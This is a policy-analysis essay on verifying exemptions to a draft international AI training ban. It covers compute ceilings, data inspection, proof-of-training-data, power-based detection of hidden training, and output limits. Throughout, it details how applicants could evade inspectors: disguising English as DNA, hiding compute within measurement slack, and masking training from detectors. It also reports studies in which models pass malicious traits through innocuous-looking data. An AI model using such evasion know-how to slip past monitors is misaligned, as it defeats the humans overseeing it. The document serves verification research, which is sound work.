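The most serious weakness is that an exemption may remove the compute cap altogether. Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft sets no higher cap for the runs it exempts from the 10^24 limit. These would be the largest legal training runs in the world, and the only protection against a disguised general model would be the inspectors' judgement that the model was narrow. Anyone who wanted to train a very large general model would have a strong reason to apply for an exemption.

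The parties could keep the protection by giving each exempted class its own compute ceiling. For example, they could allow biological sequence models up to 3 x 10^24 FLOP and refuse exemptions above 10^25 FLOP in any field. The genome model would need about two-thirds of the first limit. If its applicant lied and trained a general-purpose model instead, the methods of 2025 would produce something like DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download. That would be a serious violation, but the applicant would gain little. Without a ceiling, the same lie could produce a model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more.

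The parties should set the compute ceiling by how capable a model they could tolerate if the applicant's declaration were false, even though this will exclude a few worthwhile projects. Applicants will argue that the ceiling should reflect what their science needs, and some will have a good case, but a ceiling that rises to meet each request gives no protection against an applicant who asks for too much. The parties should also count the compute from every stage of training that goes into the finished model, as Aguirre proposes. Otherwise, an applicant could build a large model from several permitted runs.

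Even a well-chosen ceiling restricts only the computing that inspectors know about. The genome model's applicant declared 1,000 H100-equivalents. These could perform about 5 x 10^24 operations in 60 days at half speed with 8-bit numbers, which is enough to train both the genome model and DeepSeek-V3. An inspector would therefore need to measure what the chips did.

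## Checking the declared training data and code

An inspector cannot distinguish a genome model from a language model of the same size by counting operations, because the difference comes from the training data and code. The inspector has to examine both before training starts, and then establish that the finished model came from them.

### What the applicant hands over

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the genome model's developer would have to report a training run in advance even if the model had a carve-out. The developer would have to give the technical body all the training code, an estimate of the total FLOP, and access to all the training data. The body's staff would read the data under supervision, either at the training site or through a secure system, with a log of what they opened. They could not take data or storage devices away. If they got too little access, the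 body could refuse the run on that ground alone.

Scher and colleagues included these protections because training data may contain health records, trade secrets or classified material. A collection of public genomes raises few such worries. The clinic assistant's consultation transcripts are far more sensitive, but fine-tuning the assistant would probably take less than 10^22 FLOP, in which case nobody would have to declare the transcripts.

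Engineers often adjust a long training run while it is under way, so the draft lets the technical body approve a set of small changes in advance. The applicant then reports each change as it makes it. The list of approved changes needs precise wording, because permission to "replace faulty data", for instance, would let an applicant swap in almost anything partway through the run.

The European Union requires much less. The AI Act calls for a public summary of the training data, but nobody can draw a random sample from a summary, and the genome model's developer might not even have to publish one.

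### Reading the code

Before approving a run, the inspectors would also check that its code uses only techniques on the technical body's approved list. This check is a weak test of narrowness, because nearly the same code can train a network to predict the next DNA letter or the next word.

Whoever writes the list also has to decide how specific its entries should be. The closest real counterpart to the genome model is the largest version of Evo 2, a family of models that learned to predict DNA one letter at a time. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model has 40 billion parameters and took about 2.25 x 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2's design differs from the standard transformer, and its developers found that this helped considerably on long DNA sequences. If the list allowed only standard transformers, an honest genome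 project would have to use a worse design, but adding Evo 2's design without restriction would let language-model developers use it too. Allowing the design only for biological data would avoid both problems, but the inspector would then have to know what the data are.

Reading the code is still worthwhile because it exposes some frauds that are easy to commit. A single line that loads the starting parameters from a file could mean that a supposedly new model is a fine-tuned general one. The code could also fetch undeclared data partway through training, or train the network to imitate another model.

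### Finding what does not belong

The inspector can begin with the provenance records of where each file came from and what the applicant did to it. For public genomes, the inspector can download their own copy from the archive, apply the applicant's cleaning code, and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the applicant's file. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Private sequences are harder to check, but the inspector could ask the laboratory for a few stored specimens and sequence them again.

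Content classifiers, programs that sort items by what they contain, can search the whole collection. They should be good at finding English disguised as DNA, because the disguise has to preserve the patterns of English for the network to learn from it, and a classifier can look for the same patterns. But they will also flag legitimate data. DNA from soil and seawater often belongs to organisms that nobody has catalogued, so a sequence that matches nothing on record is only weak evidence of disguised text. A person has to review the doubtful cases.

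Random sampling tells the inspector how much could have slipped through. Suppose a share p of the items does not belong. A single random item is clean with probability 1 - p, and n random items are all clean with probability (1 - p)^n. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad item, the inspector sets that expression equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)

If the hidden share is 0.1%, the check needs about 3,000 samples, however large the dataset is. That number is manageable, but in a dataset of a trillion tokens (the items a network processes), a 0.1% share is still a billion hidden tokens. The next table applies the formula to the genome model, assuming it was trained on 8.3 trillion letters. The last column assumes that the cheat uses four DNA letters to encode each character of English and that a book has 90,000 words.

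| Hidden share | Samples for a 95% chance of finding it | Hidden DNA letters | Equivalent in English books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 83 billion | 38,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8.3 billion | 3,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 830 million | 380 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 8.3 million | 4 |

A network might learn a good deal of English grammar from 3,800 books, but general models train on far more text. Qwen3, a family of language models that Breslow and colleagues compared with Evo 2, learned from 36 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as much. An applicant who wanted a strong general model would have to hide a much larger share of text, and inspecting a few thousand samples would very probably reveal it.

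Sampling is much worse at finding small amounts of dangerous material. A thousand viral genomes of 30,000 letters each would make up fewer than four letters in every million, so the inspector would need about 830,000 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing from one. Searching the entire dataset for known dangerous sequences would be better.

The formula also assumes that the inspector samples stretches of equal length and recognises every bad one. An inspector who recognises only one in ten would need about 30,000 samples to find a hidden share of 0.1%. Sampling is also pointless if the applicant trains on a different dataset from the one it shows the inspector.

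### Tying the data to the finished model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a method called proof-of-training-data for catching that substitution. The applicant gives the inspector a transcript of the training run, which contains the data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters saved during training). The inspector then tests whether the declared data could have produced those checkpoints.

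The procedure starts by fixing the order of the data. The applicant hashes every item, joins the hashes, adds a number it chooses, and hashes the result. This final hash seeds a random-number generator, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order in which it reads the data. Changing one bit of one item produces a completely different order.

Without this step, a cheat could secretly train a model on forbidden data, start the declared run from parameters very close to that model's, and claim that training on the genomes had produced the result. A cheat who could choose the order of the training data, or alter individual items to suit that order, could also steer the parameters towards the secret model. Under the MIRI draft, the inspectors would see the data before the run and could calculate the hash themselves.

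Next, the applicant trains the model and saves checkpoints, as large developers do anyway. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small language model. The run covered 8.8 billion tokens in 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

The inspector can test every checkpoint with little compute because networks briefly overfit. A model does slightly better on items it has just read than on similar items it has never seen. Choi and colleagues found that this advantage peaks at the checkpoint right after the model reads the items and then fades. Invented checkpoints lack the peak, including ones made by blending two real models. The new checks tested 1% of the items in each segment and used 1.3% of the original training compute. For the genome model this would be 2.6 x 10^22 FLOP, or about 19 hours on the applicant's 1,000 chips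 at the declared rate.

For stronger evidence, the inspector re-runs part of the training. The inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains on the items that the applicant says came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the two never match exactly and the inspector must allow some tolerance. This check takes more computation and is practical only for a few segments.

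Undeclared additions are the hardest fraud to detect. The overfitting test cannot find them, because the inspector does not know which items to test. Choi and colleagues simulated such additions by adding either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of computer code to a single segment of the training run. Both times, the parameters moved unusually far during that segment, and re-running it exposed the addition. If a cheat spread the extra data through most of the run, re-running a few random segments would probably expose it. A modest addition to a few segments would escape detection.

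Suppose the genome model's training run has 100 segments and the developer has secretly added data to five of them. Without that warning sign in the parameters, an inspector who re-runs ten random segments will miss all five 58% of the time, and would have to re-run 45 segments for a 95% chance of detection. A developer could try to suppress the warning sign by skipping some declared items to make room for the hidden ones. Choi and colleagues therefore devised another test that estimates how much of a segment the developer could have skipped. It consistently distinguished segments with even small omissions from those with none.

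Choi and colleagues describe all this as an initial proposal without a proof of security. They tested it on language models with up to a billion parameters, while the genome model has 40 billion and reads DNA. Overfitting was clearer in the larger models they tested, which is encouraging, but the inspector would first need to confirm that it also appears in genome models. Their method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data do not exist in advance. Applicants should have to declare any reinforcement learning as a separate stage with its own checks.

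### Proofs that keep the data secret

Proof-of-training-data requires the applicant to show the inspector its data, code and parameters. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, which rival states may find hard to arrange. An alternative is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs.

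*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that shows how this could work. The developer first commits to a dataset and a set of parameters by publishing a coded record that fixes both without disclosing them. It then proves that training on that dataset produced those parameters. Later, an auditor can ask questions about the data or the model and receive answers with proofs attached. For example, an inspector might ask how many training items contain anything other than DNA letters, or how many match a list of dangerous viruses.

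The difficulty is the computing time these proofs need. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) compares several systems, including VeriML, which took 16.7 seconds to prove a calculation that took 1.5 seconds to run on a small image network. A faster system, zkDL, needed less than a second for each training update, but its network had only 10 million parameters, and the genome model has 4,000 times as many.

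Proving time rises steeply with network size. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take 188 days, even if its steps were no harder to prove than VGG-11's. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with present techniques.

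A more limited proof covers only a finished model's test score. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what the model scored. In benchmarks by Liang and colleagues, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

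This could be very useful for checking the ceilings in an exemption claim, because a foreign inspector could verify a score without holding the parameters. It would not help verify the data declaration, because the proof covers only the model's score. A model with undeclared training could score the same as one trained only on the declared data if the questions didn't test what the extra training had taught it. For a model as large as the genome model, the inspector still has to see the data and re-run some of the training.

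### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Even if the applicant has declared everything truthfully, a model trained partly on another model's output could have learned something that no reader would find in the data.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* with two language models, a teacher and a student. They instructed the teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that broke a strict number format and fine-tuned the student, a copy of the same original model, on the rest. In the version published in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), the student's rate of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

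Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a model that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. The researchers deleted 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student still gave malicious answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. Neither language-model classifiers nor the researchers' reading of the examples reliably found the hidden traits. A classifier should catch English in a DNA code, but a network can also learn from patterns that classifiers miss.

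Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurred only when the teacher and student had the same starting parameters or closely matched base models. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher takes one small training step from a shared starting point, a student trained to imitate the teacher's output on any data never moves against the teacher's step and almost always moves partly along it. In a small demonstration, a student network learned to recognise handwritten digits by copying the teacher's outputs on random images, even though those outputs had nothing to do with digits.

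Later experiments have produced conflicting evidence about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In the paper's tests, the effect disappeared when the whole model was fine-tuned. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model with a hidden preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the opening instruction matched the one used in training, and in 13% when there was no instruction.

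However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting parameters and different sizes, so a shared starting point is apparently not necessary. But the effect can be much weaker between unrelated models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats led another copy of Qwen to name cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but led a Llama model to do so in only a few percent.

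*Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a case in which an ability passed between models in the same way as a favourite animal, which matters more to an inspector. The teacher had learned to count letters in words. A student with the same base model improved to 59.8% accuracy at this task after training on the teacher's answers to other questions, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. A student with a different base model gained essentially nothing.

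The risk to the genome model is probably small. No teacher model generated the natural genomes, and none of these experiments passed anything as broad as a command of English through DNA. But biologists increasingly use AI to design sequences, and an applicant might add millions of them to the training data. The declaration should therefore identify every item that a model generated and name the model. Inspectors could reasonably accept output only from models they have already cleared as narrow. The hashing procedure also helps, because it prevents the applicant from giving the genome model the same starting parameters as a secret teacher.

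### Learning new rules from examples

A model can also gain an unexpected ability from entirely natural data. Language models are capable of in-context learning, which means they can work out a rule from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters. Researchers often attributed this ability to special properties of human language. Breslow and colleagues tested whether Evo 2 has it too.

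Breslow and colleagues wrote 100 puzzles, each with a hidden rule that turns one string of eight zeros and ones into another, for example by reversing it. To put a puzzle into DNA, they used one random letter for 0, another for 1, and a third to separate the examples. Evo 2 saw a series of inputs with their outputs, then a new input, and had to continue the sequence. With 128 examples, the two larger versions of Evo 2 got more than 40% of the answers exactly right, compared with about 35% for a Qwen3 language model that took slightly more compute to train. The researchers caution that the format may favour Evo 2, and present the result only as proof that the ability exists.

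A model can pass some of the puzzles without understanding anything, because the output is always the same. Breslow, Han and colleagues controlled for this in a follow-up, *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026), by shuffling the outputs among the examples. With 64 examples, the largest Evo 2 model scored 33.2% on the correct pairs and 15.2% on the shuffled ones, so it was using the relationship between input and output. A protein model scored 26.4% and 16.5%. A small chess model showed no effect and a small music model showed almost none, but Breslow and colleagues point out that a better prompt might have succeeded.

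A model that solves a third of these puzzles is far from generally capable. But an applicant can no longer argue that its model can't do a task just because the training data contained nothing like it, since a user can supply the rule in the prompt. The applicant should have to predict the model's score on puzzles of this kind, with Evo 2 as the reference. The puzzles suit a genome model much better than the four-choice questions do, because it cannot read English. A score of 70% would justify another look at the data, though it would not prove fraud.

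The modification test, which compares the fine-tuned genome model with a new network, could also give a false alarm. Breslow and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers first trained a language model on cellular automata, simple patterns that develop according to fixed rules. The model then reached the same error on language up to 1.6 times faster. If DNA gives a similar head start, an honestly declared genome model could beat the new network by more than the five points allowed in the template. A regulator would have to measure that head start on genome models of known origin before setting the allowance.

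## Checking that the declared run is the only work on the chips

An applicant could train exactly the genome model it declared, on the data it showed the inspectors, and still use the exemption to break the ban. The inspectors would also have to find out what else ran on the chips, where the model went afterwards and what the engineers were really working on.

### How an exemption could hide prohibited work

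The simplest way to disguise a general model is to declare it as a "genome model", perhaps after training it on English text encoded as DNA. The main defence against this is to check the training data and test the finished model. Monitoring the chips only helps to confirm that the tested model is the one that was trained on them.

An applicant could also train a second model alongside the declared one. The genome project has a legitimate reason to keep 1,000 chips joined by fast cables in one building for two months, and a language model needs the same equipment. The applicant could divide the chips between the two jobs, alternate between the jobs, or finish the genome model early and claim that it took the full 60 days.

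Once trained, an exempted model could contribute to a prohibited one. A developer could build it into a larger system, or use it as a teacher by training another model on its output. A real genome model would probably be a poor teacher of anything except genomics, but a general model disguised as one could be a very good teacher. Monitoring the chips would not help much, because generating sequences for a forbidden project is the same computation as generating them for a hospital. Checking the training data of later models makes more sense. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an agreement could restrict which models developers use to generate synthetic data. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could enforce such a rule only for runs above 10^22 FLOP, since nobody has to declare the data for smaller ones.

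The engineers could also develop methods for general models under the genome project's name. This takes little computing. Scher cites an analysis that found developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP, for about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. At their declared rate, the genome model's chips could do that much work in 43 minutes.

### From the declaration to the checkpoints

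Article VII of the MIRI draft gives inspectors continuous on-site access to verify all chip use at declared facilities. It lists methods they may use but leaves the procedure to the technical body. For the genome model, the procedure could start with a workload declaration stating which chips will run which program, when, and for how many operations. Inspectors would compare the chips in the hall with the facility's register, seal the racks, install cameras and trace every cable that leaves the room.

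They should also give the applicant a random number on the first day, to mix into the seed for the training run. Without it, the applicant could hand over checkpoints from a genome model it had trained before the ban began, while the chips did something else.

During the run, meters would record the power supply and network taps would record traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes taps that copy a random sample of the data passing between servers. Inspectors could compare the sample with what the declared program should have sent. A tap between servers would miss a job small enough to fit inside one server, and it would be useless if the applicant encrypted the traffic and withheld the key.

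Inspectors can also make some violations physically difficult. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so Scher and colleagues propose using slow cables to confine chips to running finished models. The genome model's 1,000 chips need fast cables during training, but inspectors could put slow ones on every other chip in the building, and on these 1,000 once the run ends. A slow link to the next hall would also stop the applicant from secretly joining two clusters.

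The applicant would save checkpoints at regular intervals and immediately give the inspectors a hash of each one. With 100 checkpoints, each segment of the run would cover 14.4 hours and 2 x 10^22 FLOP. As in proof-of-training-data, the inspectors would then re-run a few randomly chosen segments to confirm that the declared training took place.

The re-run can also reveal spare time. Suppose the engineers could run the chips at 55% of full speed but declared 39%. They would finish the genome model in about 43 days and have 17 days left, enough for another 8 x 10^23 FLOP. An inspector with efficient code would complete a 14.4-hour segment in about 10 hours and ask why the applicant had been so slow. Baker and colleagues list unnecessary slowness as a sign of undeclared work. However, they consider calculating how fast a program should run on a given cluster an open research problem, and honest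 engineers often write slow code.

### An account of the computation

At 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100-equivalents perform about 2 x 10^24 FLOP in 60 days. If inspectors could measure that total to within 5%, about 10^23 FLOP could still go unaccounted for, which is the most the MIRI draft ever permits for further training of an existing model. The applicant could use that much compute to train an openly released language model further without the required approval, and inspectors could not distinguish the work from measurement error. If the error were instead 5% of what the chips could do at full speed, the gap would be 2.6 x 10^23 FLOP.

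Power is the obvious thing to measure, because every operation uses energy and a meter outside the chips does not depend on the applicant's software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work could go undetected in a power record. They assumed a perfect meter, so the uncertainty in their results comes entirely from the chips.

The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies. It depends on the numbers being multiplied, their format, where the chip stores them and the voltage it runs at, all of which the applicant controls. An inspector can raise an alarm only if the total energy exceeds the most that an honest run could have used. The applicant therefore runs the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the difference on hidden work:

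hidden operations ≤ [(highest cost − lowest cost) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] ÷ cost of a hidden operation

The terms in the brackets are the energy per declared operation, and the overhead covers things like cooling and idle power. As an invented example, suppose a declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy and a hidden one uses 0.5. Even with no spare overhead energy, the applicant could hide 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 80% as many operations as it declared. For the genome model, that would be 1.6 x 10^24 hidden operations. The hidden work must also fit into the time the chips have left, and the lower of the two limits applies.

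Inspectors can narrow the range of resources the declared work might have used by observing the chips' operating conditions and re-running part of the work under the same conditions. They then learn roughly how much it should have used and no longer have to allow for the highest possible amount. Some uncertainty remains because re-running does not increase the resources a hidden operation needs or remove the slack in the overhead.

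Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on NVIDIA A100 chips and expressed them as shares of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. A share can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. The table applies these shares to the genome model's H100s, which may behave differently, so it is only a rough guide.

| Inspectors' evidence | Hidden work they cannot exclude, as a share of full capacity | For the genome model's chips | Multiple of the 10^23 post-training limit |
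| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power record alone, theoretical worst case | 1.16 | 6.0 x 10^24 FLOP | 60 |
| Power record alone, amount that an adversarial schedule hid | at least 0.41 | 2.1 x 10^24 FLOP | 21 |
| Power record with re-running and the tightest other restrictions | 0.059 | 3.0 x 10^23 FLOP | 3 |
| Hypothetical 5% error on the declared work | 0.02 | 1.0 x 10^23 FLOP | 1 |

If the inspectors had only a power meter, the applicant could hide the training of a second model as large as the genome model. Under the tightest restrictions, the inspectors could rule out a hidden run above the draft's 10^24 FLOP ceiling for new models, but they could still miss post-training at three times the legal limit. Four exempted runs of this size, each with 3 x 10^23 FLOP unexplained, would together leave enough compute to train a forbidden new model, if the applicants could move it from one site to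 the next.

All these figures assume that the declared work happened, which a power meter cannot confirm. Inspectors therefore need to re-run training work, both to confirm that the genome model was trained as declared and to find out what resources its training should have used.

### Recognising hidden training

Electrical measurements can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detection program only to the permitted work (inference and idling) and had it flag anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating.

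The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples containing training under each of five disguises. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier classifiers, which learned from labelled examples of training, did well on familiar cases, but one caught only 43% of training under a disguise absent from its examples.

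The method depends heavily on recordings that contain only permitted work. Kimpson added 18 samples of training, 90 seconds in all, to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The program then missed all the hidden training in a test where training and inference shared the chip without pauses. It still caught undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so a routine test of the equipment would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to control what runs during the recordings. They could instead record on their own chips, as Baker and colleagues propose, but then the pattern would have to carry over from one chip to another.

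A power meter for a whole building may be enough to detect large training runs. Training repeats the same step many thousands of times, and when all the chips work in sync, the building's power use rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in a facility that had declared only inference, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needed only two meter readings a second.

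Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the program. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

These results are encouraging for the clinic assistant, whose servers would mostly be doing inference. They are much less relevant to the genome model while it trains, because its declared work is training. Both studies looked for training hidden behind inference, and neither tested whether an inspector could recognise one training run hidden behind another. Until someone tests this, inspectors at the genome project would have to rely on re-running and the account of computation.

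### What inspectors could use now

Inspection could begin with people and simple, existing equipment such as seals, cameras, power meters and slow cables. Checking that a chip is switched off also requires no new technology. The MIRI draft uses this check as its fallback when the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what some chips are doing. The owner must then turn those chips off and let inspectors verify that they stay off.

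The more sophisticated checks are further from being ready. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. The technical layers are security features inside the chips, network taps, and physical sensors combined with re-running. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They conclude that the layers based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that cheats will probably be able to get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

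Features inside the chip would give the most detailed evidence, since a chip could sign a record of every program it ran. But the inspector would have to trust a chip that the applicant controls and that a rival state may have designed. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Scher and colleagues think mechanisms that could withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months.

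Network taps are easier to add to existing machines, at least between servers. Manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around individual chips to record everything that passes between them. Re-running is possible today on a small scale, but it still needs a trusted cluster and better defences against faked runs.

Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they accept that smaller projects could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. The genome model's exempted run, on 1,000 chips for 60 days, is at or below the lower end of that range, and a hidden job beside it would be even smaller.

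### Research under an applicant's name

Inspectors will not find an experiment of 10^21 FLOP by accounting for computation, since it is only one two-thousandth the size of the genome run. To stop applicants from using an exemption as cover for research on general methods, inspectors have to look at code, documents and people.

The MIRI draft would let the United States and China interview researchers, track where people with relevant experience work, and place auditors in selected high-risk organisations. Its examples include projects that are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research", and many exempted projects would fit that description. A genomics laboratory that suddenly hired twenty language-model engineers would deserve a visit, although it might have hired them for their general engineering skills.

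Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on research. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking the use of declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Several of the twelve would suit an exempted applicant:

- AI systems could review all its code and experiment logs, and report only possible violations to a person.
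- The applicant could register its research plans in advance and submit results before publication.
- Five or more employees from different divisions could periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research was under way. This is cheap, but Scher expects it to be ineffective against a highly competent cheat.
- Inspectors could test models for improvements that the declared methods and computing do not explain. A surprising result would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

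Scher says whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements would be straightforward to set up. He cites the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He thinks chip-use verification in particular still needs significant research. Automated code review also has unsolved problems, because inspectors would have to know that the applicant had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Lie detectors have never been shown to be reliable for screening, though he thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look.

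A group that discovers a better general method with a few hidden chips still needs a large cluster to exploit it. If all the large clusters are under inspection, an exempted run would be an attractive place to try the method at scale. Inspectors who check the run's training code against the approved list could catch it then, even if they had missed the original research.

Honest applicants also need a way to report accidental discoveries. The genome project's engineers, for example, might come across a better general training method. The draft requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such discoveries. Without one, the engineers would have to either publish something dangerous or conceal it, and an inspector who later found the concealed work would reasonably suspect that they had done it deliberately.

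Checks that depend on people will weaken as AI systems do more of the research. Each engineer on a secret project is a possible informant, so a project that runs mainly on AI agents may have very few. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. An inspector would then need to monitor the work of the applicant's general-purpose AI assistants as well as that of its staff, even if the exempted model works only with DNA.

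### Trade secrets and access

Every check in this section could let the inspector steal information from the applicant. Re-running exposes the applicant's code, data and parameters, and taps copy its traffic. Even physical measurements can leak information. Kimpson and colleagues cite researchers who worked out a model's design from the magnetic signals of the chip running it.

Baker and colleagues propose a shared cluster as one remedy. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers inside a room that the applicant's side guards from outside. A lot of information could go in, but the guards would block radio signals, search people as they left, and let out only a small agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail". For sensors, both sides could approve a simple public design, keep the devices off the internet, and take a random sample apart to check for hidden functions. Interviewers could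 ask only a narrow set of questions agreed beforehand.

Confidential computing is a possible alternative to the guarded room. It is a chip feature that lets two parties run an approved program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. As with other features inside the chip, someone who breaks the chip's security can read the secrets or forge the result.

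Keeping the tests secret creates a further conflict. An applicant that knows exactly what the inspectors will run can prepare a model or a dataset to pass, but if it doesn't know, the inspectors could use a test to extract its secrets. Limiting the output to a single word reduces the second risk but doesn't remove it, because many one-word answers can together reveal a lot. The two sides would therefore have to agree on a maximum number of tests as well as the size of each answer.

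The draft also lets sensitive sites, such as military data centres, replace some physical access with automated monitoring. This may be necessary to get governments to sign, but it would work poorly for exempted training. An army could host the genome model in a building that foreign inspectors can barely enter, so inspection would be lightest for the runs with the most room for cheating.

It would be better to train exempted models in separate halls that contain nothing else. Inspectors could then have full access without seeing the owner's other work, and they would have fewer chips and cables to account for. This would be somewhat more expensive and less convenient for the applicant, but that seems fair in return for permission to do what everyone else must not. An applicant with secrets it cannot risk could still train a smaller model that needs no exemption. Governments should also limit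 what inspectors may do with their findings. Scher warns that officials could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and a laboratory that fears this has a good reason to keep inspectors out even when it has nothing to hide.

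## Restricting inputs, outputs and architecture

Inspectors who know exactly how an applicant trained the genome model must still work out what people could do with it. This is easier if the system accepts only certain inputs, returns only certain outputs and uses a fixed amount of computation for each request. For example, a system that outputs only a number between 0 and 1 cannot return a working computer program in any single answer.

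The table gives five such restrictions. The serving hardware is the set of computers that run the finished model for its users.

| Restriction | What it guarantees | Check in the code | Check on the serving hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs of one type, such as DNA letters with a species label | Nobody can type an instruction in ordinary words | The program rejects every other character | Send thousands of malformed requests and confirm that all of them fail |
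| Output limited to a score or a set of coordinates | Each answer carries at most a known amount of information | The network's last layer has the declared number of outputs, and the program rounds them | Compare the traffic leaving the machine with the declared maximum |
| No text or code in the output | Users get no readable explanations or programs | No component that handles a request can produce words | List every model in the machine's memory |
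| No persistent memory | One request cannot affect the next | The program cannot write to the parameter file and clears its working memory after each answer | Hash the parameters before and after use, and repeat the same requests in a different order |
| Fixed computation per request | The system cannot work longer on a harder problem | No loop runs for longer because of what the model produces | Measure time and energy for easy and hard requests |

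These guarantees cover only the system itself, and a user can bypass some of them from outside. If a system keeps no memory between requests, its user can still save an answer and paste it into the next request. This is especially easy with a model that both reads and writes DNA. A user can also get more computation than one request allows by sending many requests in a row.

Fixed computation suits classifiers better than models that generate sequences. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, usually passes each input through its layers once. A model that generates a sequence runs again for every item and uses its earlier output as input, so a longer answer gives it more steps to work on a problem. The genome model generates sequences, so its applicant would have to declare a maximum length.

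It also matters whether a restriction comes from the network's design or from the software around it. Breslow and colleagues report that Evo 2, the real model closest to the genome model, reads its input as bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, enough for every English letter, so the input format does not restrict the model to DNA. The genome model's applicant could instead build an input layer with entries only for the four DNA letters and the species labels, and inspectors could confirm this by counting the entries.

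### How much information an answer can carry

If a system can give N different answers, each answer carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. A classifier with 1,000 labels outputs at most about 10 bits per request. A sequence of L items, each with V possible values, can carry up to L × log₂ V bits.

| Answer | Calculation | Maximum bits |
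| --- | --- | --- |
| One of 1,000 labels | log₂ 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 DNA letters | 1,000 × log₂ 4 | 2,000 |
| Positions of 300 amino acids in a protein, with 1,000 possible values for each coordinate | 300 × 3 × log₂ 1,000 | 9,000 |
| A page of text: 650 word fragments from Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,669 | 650 × log₂ 151,669 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 labels, each with a 32-bit probability | 1,000 × 32 | 32,000 |
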